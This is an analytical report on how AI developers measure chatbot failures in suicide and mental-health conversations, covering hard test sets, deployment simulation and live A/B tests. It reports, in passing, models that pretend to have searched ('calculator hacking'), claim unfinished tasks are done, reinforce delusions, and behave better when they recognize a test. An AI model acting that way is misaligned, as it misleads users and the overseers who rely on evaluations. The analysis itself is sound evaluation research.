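The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5, and some noted that the users repeated themselves. A persona's intended level of disclosure matched what clinicians saw in the conversation only 36.5% of the time. This is a problem for a hard test set because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are among the hardest cases, and a simulated user who was supposed to hint at them may have stated them outright.

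*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, which differed in their instructions and in how much the model reasoned before replying. Every configuration got the same 200 fictional cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes together, and included 40 with no risk. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, and the best configurations were only 0.01 points apart.

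Despite these high scores, the models were weak in one area, exploring risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Scores for exploring risk averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93, while those for clinical judgment averaged 99.8. Weaker models often offered support without asking questions that would reveal how much danger the user was in. Bentley and colleagues found the same weakness with a different rubric. Their main judge gave half of the conversations the worst rating for failing to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research by the company Mpathic, which had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged gradually.

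Three separately built sets point the same way, which is better evidence of a real weakness than any one score. The individual scores need more caution. K-Bench's automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but this figure isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with VERA-MH's 0.81. The judge matched the consensus on every clinical judgment item, but if nearly all of those replies were good, as the average score of 99.8 suggests, a judge that passed everything would have done almost as well. On the severity of suicide risk, where there was more to disagree about, the judge matched the consensus 77.5% of the time.

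Vowels and colleagues also compared their simulated patients with real users and found substantial overlap in the language the two groups used. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only the no-risk cases. It is much stronger evidence that the simulated small talk and everyday worries are realistic than that the simulated crises are.

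### Saturation and replacement

A test set is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. The same OpenAI addendum includes a test of replies to images and text about self-harm on which the August and October models both scored 99.4%. The October model may have been safer with such images, but this test couldn't have detected much improvement. *Fixing AI’s massive suicide problem* reports that Gemini 3 Preview was the first model to score 100% on a single-prompt test from the journaling app Rosebud. Anthropic's clear-risk test is also nearly saturated, and Opus 4.1's results show that a near-perfect score on single messages can be a poor guide to how a model handles longer conversations.

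Developers respond by making the tests harder. OpenAI designs its sensitive-conversation sets so that models don't yet approach a perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 announced "new, higher-difficulty assessments" among its safeguard tests. A couple of months later, Anthropic began testing suicide and self-harm separately from disordered eating, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Vowels and colleagues plan to keep adding harder cases to K-Bench.

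Another reason to replace a test set is that models can learn it. VERA-MH's code, personas and rubric are public, so anyone can inspect or improve them. Each run generates new conversations, so memorizing answers doesn't help, but a developer could still train a model to do well on the personas and rubric. K-Bench's cases and scoring examples are private for this reason, so outsiders have to trust that the cases are good. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their own sets discussed here private, but this doesn't protect against tuning in the same way, because each developer has access to both the test and the model.

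Replacement makes it hard to follow progress. If a model scores 95% on last year's set and its successor scores 80% on this year's, the successor may be better, worse or the same. Replacement also brings back the selection effect. If a developer builds each new set from the current model's failures, the current model starts with a low score and the next one has an advantage. A developer that did this with every release could report a large improvement each time, even if each model had as many weaknesses as the last, just different ones. To guard against this, the developer could keep running new models on the older sets, and add the new model's own failures to the new set before comparing the two models.

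## From a relative reduction to a number of failures

A model's failure rate in deployment is a weighted average over all the kinds of conversation that users have with it. If *s*ₖ is the share of all turns that belong to kind *k*, and *f*ₖ is the share of those turns in which the model fails, then

failure rate = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ

A hard set measures only one or a few of the *f*'s, not the *s*'s or how the model does in easier conversations, which are probably far more common.

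### Two cases with the same test score

OpenAI estimates that 50 in every 100,000 ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a few of those 50 resemble the messages in a hard set, and the model fails on 40% of those few. The rest of the 50 are ordinary, and the model fails on them much less often. An update then cuts the failure rate on the hard messages by 65%, from 40% to 14%, and changes nothing else.

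| Per 100,000 messages | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard messages | 5, of which 40% fail | 1, of which 40% fail |
| Ordinary suicidal messages | 45, of which 1% fail | 49, of which 3% fail |
| Failures before the update | 2.00 + 0.45 = 2.45 | 0.40 + 1.47 = 1.87 |
| Failures after the update | 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15 | 0.14 + 1.47 = 1.61 |
| Reduction in all failures | 53% | 14% |

The developer would get the same test result in both cases. But for every billion messages, the update prevents 13,000 failures in case A and 2,600 in case B. The overall reduction is the reduction on hard messages multiplied by the share of failures that come from hard messages. That share is 82% in case A and 21% in case B.

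The example assumes that the update doesn't change the failure rate on ordinary messages, which testing on a hard set can't confirm. In case B, a rise in that rate from 3% to about 3.5% would cancel the whole benefit. A developer would need nearly 18,000 ordinary suicidal messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small.

It is hard to tell which case is closer to reality. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which based its simulations on documented cases of harm, found that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when users express distress only indirectly. This suggests many failures come from messages that don't look like emergencies, as in case B. But the percentage depends on how many replies the researchers generated at each stage, so it doesn't estimate where failures occur in real traffic.

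Developers have also tested emergencies more than anything else. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that, because of this focus, less is known about how well models handle other kinds of mental health conversation. OpenAI built the benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to help fill that gap. It should supply some of the missing *f*'s, but a developer would still need the *s*'s to calculate a total.

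### OpenAI's claim about production traffic

A company with access to production traffic can sample real conversations and count the failures instead of estimating each term separately. OpenAI's reported reduction of 65% to 80% is largely a claim about such counts, which makes it potentially more informative than the company's hard-set scores. The range comes from three separate estimates, not a margin of error: 65% for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance.

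All three estimates use the August 15 version of GPT-5 as the baseline, but OpenAI describes them differently. The estimate for psychosis and mania covers "challenging conversations" in production traffic. If OpenAI means only the harder ones, the estimate omits the sum's terms for ordinary conversations and has the same problem as the example. The estimate for suicide and self-harm reflects "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model. If those safeguards include rerouting to safer models, part of the 65% may come from a change in which model replied. Rerouting would still help users, but the 65% would then overstate how much the model itself improved.

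The choice of baseline could matter too. Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* that OpenAI made GPT-5 more sycophantic after users protested against its launch version. If the August 15 version already included that change, some of the reduction may have just reversed its effects. A comparison with the launch version would help settle this, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

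OpenAI used a strict standard, counting as a failure any reply that did "not fully comply with desired behavior" under its taxonomies, the detailed guides in which it describes good and bad replies. A supportive reply with one minor omission could therefore count as a failure, as would a dangerous one. OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the reduction therefore partly measures how well the model learned OpenAI's definitions, and it won't capture anything that matters to users but is missing from those definitions.

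The largest gap is that OpenAI gave no absolute failure rates. A 65% reduction would prevent 6.5 failures per 100,000 messages if the old model failed on 20% of suicidal messages, but only about 0.3 if it failed on 1%. OpenAI also gave no sample sizes or confidence intervals for the production estimates. If it found 100 failures before the update and 35 in an equally large sample afterward, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 49% to 76%. With 20 failures before and 7 after, it would run from about 17% to 85%.

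### What critics asked for

The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler responded with an essay in the New York Times, mainly disputing a broader claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and could soon allow erotica for adults. "Prove it," Adler wrote, according to Tangermann. In an abridged reprint, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler asks for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. He called the prevalence figures a good first step but objected that OpenAI had given no earlier figures for comparison.

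Three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, in a post for Georgetown Law (2025), asked for independent audits, safety results published before each release, and measurements repeated over time so that the public could see whether harms were declining. They also asked companies to disclose how session length affects sycophantic replies. Casey Newton, writing in Platformer, hoped to see updated data within six months or a year on whether the model changes had reduced the harms OpenAI was tracking.

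Some of these requests concern something other than the claimed 65% to 80% reduction. A history of how many users show signs of crisis would track the *s*'s. That number could rise because ChatGPT attracted more users in distress, even while the model's replies improved. To check the reduction, outsiders would need to know how many conversations OpenAI sampled and how many failures it found, before and after the update, and how it selected and graded the conversations. OpenAI could publish all of this without releasing any transcripts.

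In 2026, the Stanford psychiatrist Eric Lin was still asking for "more data transparency from the big model companies" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). OpenAI has since released some production failure rates through Williams and colleagues, but for its Thinking models, not for the default model that the October 2025 claim describes.

### From replies to people

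If each reply independently has a 1% chance of failure, a user's chance of at least one failure rises from 18% after 20 replies to 45% after 60. If the chance per reply is 0.1%, the user's chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 700 replies.

When failures are clustered, fewer people are affected, but each of them gets more bad replies. If 1,000 people each receive 60 replies and 1% of all those replies are failures, there are about 600 failures however they are distributed.

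| Where the failures fall | People with at least one failure | Failures per affected person |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across all replies | 453 | 1.3 |
| On 20% of replies to 50 people, and on no one else | 50 | 12 |
| On every reply to 10 people, and on no one else | 10 | 60 |

Clustering also changes what a relative reduction means, and updates reported as the same 65% reduction in failures can leave different numbers of people affected. In the first row, a 65% reduction lowers the number of people affected from 453 to about 190. In the second row, the result depends on how the update reduces failures. If it lowers the failure rate for all 50 people from 20% to 7%, about 49 of them will still get at least one bad reply. If it fixes the problem completely for 65% of them and does nothing for the rest, only 17 or 18 will still be affected.

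There is good evidence that failures aren't independent. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with 30 psychiatric profiles. Each profile combined a vulnerability, such as depression or mania, with an aim, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. An automated judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was at each turn. The scores tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis.

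The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a rise. A clustering algorithm set to find four groups will find four even in random data, so the groups alone prove little. But they were unevenly distributed across chatbots and kinds of user, which is more informative and suggests that some users are much more likely than others to get a run of bad replies. The simulated users were stress-testing the chatbots, however, so real conversations may escalate less.

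The same is true across conversations, because some people return to a chatbot repeatedly. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that, according to court documents in one family's lawsuit against OpenAI, suicide was mentioned almost 1,300 times in conversations between ChatGPT and a 16-year-old who later died. Mills Rodrigo describes studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots, an average of about 21,000 messages per person. These are extreme cases that researchers found because something had gone wrong, but they show how very few people can account for many crisis turns.

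### Why long conversations matter

More replies mean more chances for a failure even if the model stays equally reliable throughout, and models often become less reliable as a conversation goes on. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thinking and some not, at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. They asked 49 models and 8 clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. The models' scores on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV, fell as the preceding conversation got longer. The clinicians' F1 averaged 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns.

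Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns, so a decline doesn't necessarily make a model worse than a person. Length alone didn't explain the decline. In further tests of the 12 best models, the content of the earlier conversation also mattered, and adversarial content lowered performance the most. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts but much less in the adversarial conversations. The study measured detection rather than replies, but a model that no longer detects a suicidal statement is unlikely to respond to it well.

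*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found that a safety system designed to track risk across a conversation did not perform significantly worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in those of up to 10. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about conversations that run to hundreds of turns.

OpenAI tested this problem on a set of long conversations chosen for their high likelihood of failure. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". This is a good result on a hard set, but OpenAI didn't say whether the figure referred to conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contained no failure, and each had 60 independent replies, the failure rate would be about 0.09% per reply. If 95% of replies were acceptable, a conversation of the same length would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. The difference would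 be smaller if failures clustered in the same conversations, but without knowing the unit and the length of the conversations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often a user in a long conversation would get a bad reply.

Shortening conversations also reduces exposure. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of failure, stopping after 30 replies instead of 60 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 45% to 26%. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminders to take a break during marathon sessions, after a study found problems among heavy users. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. OpenAI later added the reminders, but they reduce exposure only if people stop, and a person in crisis who closes the chat isn't necessarily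 safer.

### Failures and harms

Even an exact count of failures wouldn't be a count of harms, because some failures are much worse than others. To estimate harm, each term in the sum needs another factor, *h*ₖ, for the average harm that a failure of that kind does:

expected harm = *s*₁*f*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂*h*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ*h*ₙ

Suppose a model produces 100 mild failures and 5 severe ones, and an update eliminates 90 of the mild failures but none of the severe ones. The number of failures falls by 86%, but if a severe failure does 100 times as much harm as a mild one, total harm falls by only 15%. An update that instead eliminated only the 5 severe failures would reduce the number of failures by 5% and total harm by 83%.

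The distinction makes a large difference in ordinary medicine. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians rated 888 chatbot answers to medical questions. They called 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe, so counting problematic answers as failures, rather than unsafe ones, gives more than four times as many.

Reporting each kind of failure separately avoids some of this trouble. In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published results for 77 variants of AI models, grading 14 behaviors separately across more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model,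 compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce described half of the 14 behaviors as exploratory, meaning that their effects are less well understood than those of the others. A single failure rate would have combined the gravest behavior, which has nearly disappeared in newer models, with behaviors that persist but have less certain effects.

The harm of a reply also depends on who receives it. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks for reassurance about contamination. Reassurance would comfort most people, but for this user it can sustain a cycle of compulsive checking. A grader who sees one friendly, accurate reply may have no reason to mark it as a failure. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a similar problem with dependence, which can develop over months of comforting replies without any obvious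 violation. A count of failures may miss harms like these, however carefully the developer samples and grades.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found signs that reducing one kind of harm could increase another. They inferred this from patterns across conversations and models, not from changing a model and measuring the result. Most of the variation in their scores lay along a single dimension, from therapeutic to concerning, so a model that did well on one risk usually did well on others. The trade-offs seem real but secondary to this overall pattern.

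Choosing values for *h* is difficult because few studies track what happens to users. A 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, summarized by SmarterArticles, cataloged 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur and how they affect users. For now, a developer that wants to weight failures by severity has to rely mostly on clinicians' judgments of how dangerous a reply looks.

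## Whether hard-set scores predict deployment

A developer can test whether hard-set scores predict deployment by comparing several models' failure rates on the hard set with their failure rates in production. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the production traffic. OpenAI published such a comparison for four of its models in June 2026, in the study by Williams and colleagues. The researchers mainly wanted to test deployment simulation, an alternative to hard sets.

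### How deployment simulation works

In a deployment simulation, the developer takes a random sample of recent conversations between users and its current model. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then checks that reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. After releasing the new model, the developer runs the same grader on a sample of its real conversations to see how close the forecast was.

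OpenAI's hard set also comes from real conversations, but it consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation replays whatever people happened to write, so nearly all of its conversations have nothing to do with a crisis. But its result is already a number of failures per 100,000 turns of ordinary use, so it needs no conversion.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million production conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before replying. They tracked 20 categories of failure, 11 for disallowed content and 9 for behavior such as claiming to have finished a task that the model had not done. Three of the categories concern crises or dependence:

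- Self-harm: unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide.
- Mental health: mirroring, reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.
- Emotional reliance: encouraging harmful dependency or exclusivity.

A reply that merely overlooked a hint of suicidal thinking might not count as a failure under any of these standards.

### Direction and size of the changes

The simplest prediction to make from a test is whether failures will become more or less common after a release. The researchers had hard-set scores for nine categories across three releases, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the production failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard set did so in 7.

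Simulation's lead over the hard set is partly due to how the researchers counted ties. Three of the hard set's six misses were in the extremism category, where no model failed any hard prompt, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard set in 7 of 10. In the 14 comparisons where production rates changed less, the hard set was right nine times and simulation eight, neither much better than guessing.

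None of the 13 comparisons concerns self-harm, because the production rate of self-harm failures never changed by a factor of 1.5 between releases. Mental health and emotional reliance aren't among the nine categories. The result is therefore evidence about content such as hate and extremism, and we can only guess that it carries over to crisis conversations.

In the same data, improvements on the hard set were larger than those in production. Hard-set failures fell in 10 of the 27 comparisons. Production failures fell by a smaller percentage in seven of these and didn't fall in the other three. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, failures involving hate fell by 87% on the hard set and by 53% in production. Eight of the ten comparisons come from that one release, so they are far from independent. But the production figures for hate represent roughly 76 failures before and 36 after,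 enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between the two percentages.

Increases in failures don't follow the same pattern. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hate failures rose by about a third on the hard set but more than tripled in production. This could be because the hard set was built from known failures, so it fully reflects fixes to those failures but can miss new problems.

### The self-harm results

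| Model | Hard-set failures | Production failures per 100,000 turns | Simulation forecast per 100,000 turns | Production conversations sampled | Approximate failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 | none | 200,000 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 | 6.2 | 200,000 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 | 1.3 | 200,000 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 | 5.5 | 700,000 | 26 |

The last column is an estimate, the production rate multiplied by the approximate sample size that Williams and colleagues give.

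From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, self-harm failures fell by 82% on the hard set and by 33% in production. A developer could have truthfully announced a reduction on its test that was more than twice as large as the reduction for users.

The 33% fall is very uncertain, because it compares about 11 failures with about 26 in a sample three and a half times as large. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 67% to a rise of 37%. If the true rate hadn't changed, an apparent fall at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time. The production data therefore don't establish that GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.1 in this respect, though they do make a fall as large as 82% unlikely.

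The hard-set result has a margin of error too, but we can't calculate it because the study doesn't give the number of self-harm prompts. The next model's score suggests the margin may be wide. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a self-harm score of 95.9%, down from 98.7% for GPT-5.4. Failures therefore rose from 1.3% back to 4.1%, yet OpenAI described the two models as performing on par.

Besides sampling error, changes over time complicate the comparison. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt or changes in what people used ChatGPT for. The GPT-5.1 sample covers four weeks in November and December, and the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March, so part of the 33% may not be due to the model.

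If the 82% and the 33% were both exact, and the newer model had improved only on messages like those in the hard set, such messages would account for about 40% of OpenAI's production failures (0.33/0.82). That share is between those in the previous section's example, where hard messages caused 82% of failures in one case and 21% in the other. But there were so few production failures that the actual share could be almost anything from zero to about 80%.

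The ratio between hard-set and production failure rates also varies between models. GPT-5.1's failure rate on the hard set was about 1,300 times its rate in production, and GPT-5.4's was about 350 times. An outsider could not have worked out the production rates from the hard-set scores alone.

Simulation was no better than the hard set for self-harm. It correctly predicted the same two of the three directions, and its forecast for GPT-5.2 was nearly four times too low. If the researchers replayed about 200,000 conversations for that forecast, the predicted rate of 1.3 per 100,000 represents only two or three failures.

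GPT-5.4 had 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, or 37,000 per billion. OpenAI estimates that 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If all the failures were replies to such messages, the model failed on about 7% of them. This is a very rough estimate, because the two rates come from different models, periods and groups of users.

### Where simulation failed

For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was to assume that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The other was to convert GPT-5.4's hard-set score into a production rate, using the relationship between score and rate in the three earlier models. They had no comparable hard-set scores for mental health or emotional reliance.

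| Failures per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast from hard set | GPT-5.4, forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | none | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | none | 10.6 | 32.1 |

(GPT-5.2's self-harm rate is 5.1 here and 5.0 in the earlier table because the researchers slightly adjust small counts before using them as forecasts.)

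In all three categories, simulation did worse than assuming no change. For self-harm it also did worse than the hard set, although the hard set may have done better by luck, since its conversion was fitted to only three earlier models. Chance could account for much of the small misses for self-harm and mental health, but not for much of the miss for emotional reliance. At a rate of 32.1 per 100,000, the researchers would have found about 225 emotional reliance failures, three times as many as they had forecast. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become slightly less common, but it became two and a half times as common.

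Simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes the old rate hard to beat. That is a fair explanation, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

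The forecasts look better by other measures. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when some failures are a hundred times as common as others, as they are here. Repeating the previous model's rates would presumably produce one too.

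The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. Because the users' messages matched production, any remaining difference had to come from how the simulation ran the model. This difference was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of 3, so the difference must explain at least part of that error. The researchers suspect it arose mainly because the software they used to run the model did not match the software behind ChatGPT, a mismatch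 they have since fixed.

The simulation also regenerates only one reply, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones, which is a particular problem for crisis conversations. If a new model gradually encourages a user to depend on it, the replayed conversations won't contain that history. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. But they don't break this result down by category, and an improvement for emotional reliance or delusions could disappear in an average over 20 kinds of failure, most of which don't need a long conversation to develop.

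The researchers also excluded users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and apps that other companies build on the models. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may well prefer a Temporary Chat. The check after release wouldn't reveal whether these exclusions skewed the forecast, because it makes the same exclusions. It also uses the same grader, so any kind of failure that the grader always misses would be absent from both numbers, and they would still agree.

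### What the researchers fixed in advance

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and tests before they see the results, which stops them from choosing a favorable analysis afterward. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4: that simulation would forecast failure rates better than the previous model's rates would, that it would forecast them better than the hard set would, and that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT turns.

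The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they filed new forecasts without changing the hypotheses or tests. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day. The main forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, but the researchers made them after deployment, whereas a developer would have to make them before.

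After seeing the results, they found two mistakes. They had calculated the hard-set forecasts incorrectly, and fixing this made the hard set perform better. They had also mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made simulation look better against the previous rates.

| Stage | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against hard set |
|---|---|---|
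| March forecasts | *p* = 0.64 | *p* = 0.13 |
| April forecasts | *p* = 0.20 | *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | *p* = 0.66 | *p* = 0.047 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this favorable to simulation if simulation were no better. The study gives no support to the claim that simulation beats assuming no change. It gives some support to the claim that simulation beats the hard set, but the researchers say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmatory. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages, since the April results alone would have looked much stronger.

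These tests are also weak evidence about crisis conversations, because the scoring method gives far more weight to common failures than to rare ones. In the comparison with previous rates, the miss on fabricated facts counted about 700 times as much as the miss on self-harm, so a method could pass both tests and still be useless for conversations about suicide.

The 12 of 13 result wasn't one of the preregistered hypotheses. Nine of the 13 comparisons concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose production results already existed when the researchers ran the simulations. For GPT-5.4, simulation was right in all four comparisons and the hard set in two. One of the hard set's two misses was a tie on extremism.

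The third hypothesis held up, since an audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The researchers also found that the same audit, run on simulated conversations, would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Simulation may be more useful for finding unexpected problems than for estimating rates, although this is one example and the behavior was relatively common.

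### Tests on live users

A developer can also run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new model while others keep the old one, and compare the groups' failure rates. This avoids most of the problems with simulation, because real users respond to the new model's own replies and both groups use ChatGPT in the same weeks. However, people in crisis may receive the bad replies, and a small test will contain very few failures.

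OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares hard-set scores with early results from such tests. "Instant" is the faster version of the model. The comparison models are the October version of GPT-5 Instant and the original GPT-5 Thinking.

| GPT-5.1 version and category | Hard-set failures, old to new | Early result with live users |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 5.6% to 11.7% | slightly better, low confidence |
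| Thinking, mental health | 53.4% to 31.6% | slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% to 5.5% | worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 18.8% to 21.5% | better, high confidence |

For GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health failures doubled on the hard set but seemed to become slightly rarer among users. Confidence in the live result was low, so this disagreement could easily be noise. The two tests conflict most clearly on emotional reliance in GPT-5.1 Thinking, where performance declined slightly on the hard set but improved in the live test. OpenAI reported the live improvement with high statistical confidence, but it gives no rates or sample sizes for the live tests, so we can't tell how large the improvement was.

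OpenAI describes the hard set as "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". Like Anthropic's stress test, it therefore largely measures how well a model recovers from an older model's mistakes. A new model that rarely makes mistakes itself would seldom need to recover from them in deployment, so it could be worse at recovering, and score lower on the hard set, but still produce fewer failures in deployment overall.

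A similar conflict appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the update, includes a test in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies. On self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. On the ordinary hard set, self-harm failures barely changed, from 6.3% to 6.6%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies in its online experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

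OpenAI may have been right to trust the live results, but we can't tell from what it published, because finding no increase in failures is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. Suppose the old model fails on 4 turns per 100,000 and each group in the experiment contributes 100,000 turns. Even if the new model failed three times as often, the result would be about 4 failures against 12, which falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

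### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published a forecast based on simulation in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). It replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 with its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, a reduction of roughly 40% before rounding.

OpenAI compared the new model's simulation with a simulation of GPT-5.5, not with GPT-5.5's observed rate. This is sensible, because any flaw that affects both simulations equally cancels out. But the evidence for the reduction is fairly weak. OpenAI called a change significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and it didn't correct for testing several categories. With around ten categories, up to one false alarm would be normal. OpenAI found two significant changes, this reduction and a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content.

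Changes in measurement probably explain the differences between these rates and the earlier study's much better than real changes in the models do, although real changes of this size in opposite directions are possible. For mental health, GPT-5.4's failure rate was 5.2 per 100,000 turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.02% is 20 per 100,000, about four times higher. For harassment, GPT-5.4's rate was 63.4 per 100,000, and the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is 8.6, about seven times lower.

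OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that changes to its simulation since the GPT-5.5 card made it infeasible to check that card's forecasts fairly. The set of conversations may have changed too, since the earlier study covered only Thinking models. The fall from 0.03% to 0.02% is meaningful because OpenAI measured both rates in the same way at the same time, but neither rate can be compared with the 5.2.

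This makes a forecast much less useful, because a forecast holds a developer to account only if someone later checks it with the same methods. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future cards. The simulation itself appears to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the simulated rate for the typical category was within a factor of 1.2 of the observed rate. That tests how realistically the simulation runs a model, but it doesn't test how well the simulation anticipates a new model's users.

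In the safety and alignment sections of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI reports simulation only for coding work by its own employees. It evaluates crisis conversations with hard sets and simulated users. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, and OpenAI repeats its warning that their error rates don't represent average production traffic. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later that month, did about as well as their predecessors with the simulated users.

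The Astra results also raise doubt about whether simulation keeps models from recognizing a test, which is one of its main attractions. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, and it labeled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. Those traditional evaluations covered subjects such as coding and mathematics, so the result may not apply to hard sets built from real crisis conversations. Test recognition is a greater concern for tests with simulated users, such as VERA-MH and K-Bench.

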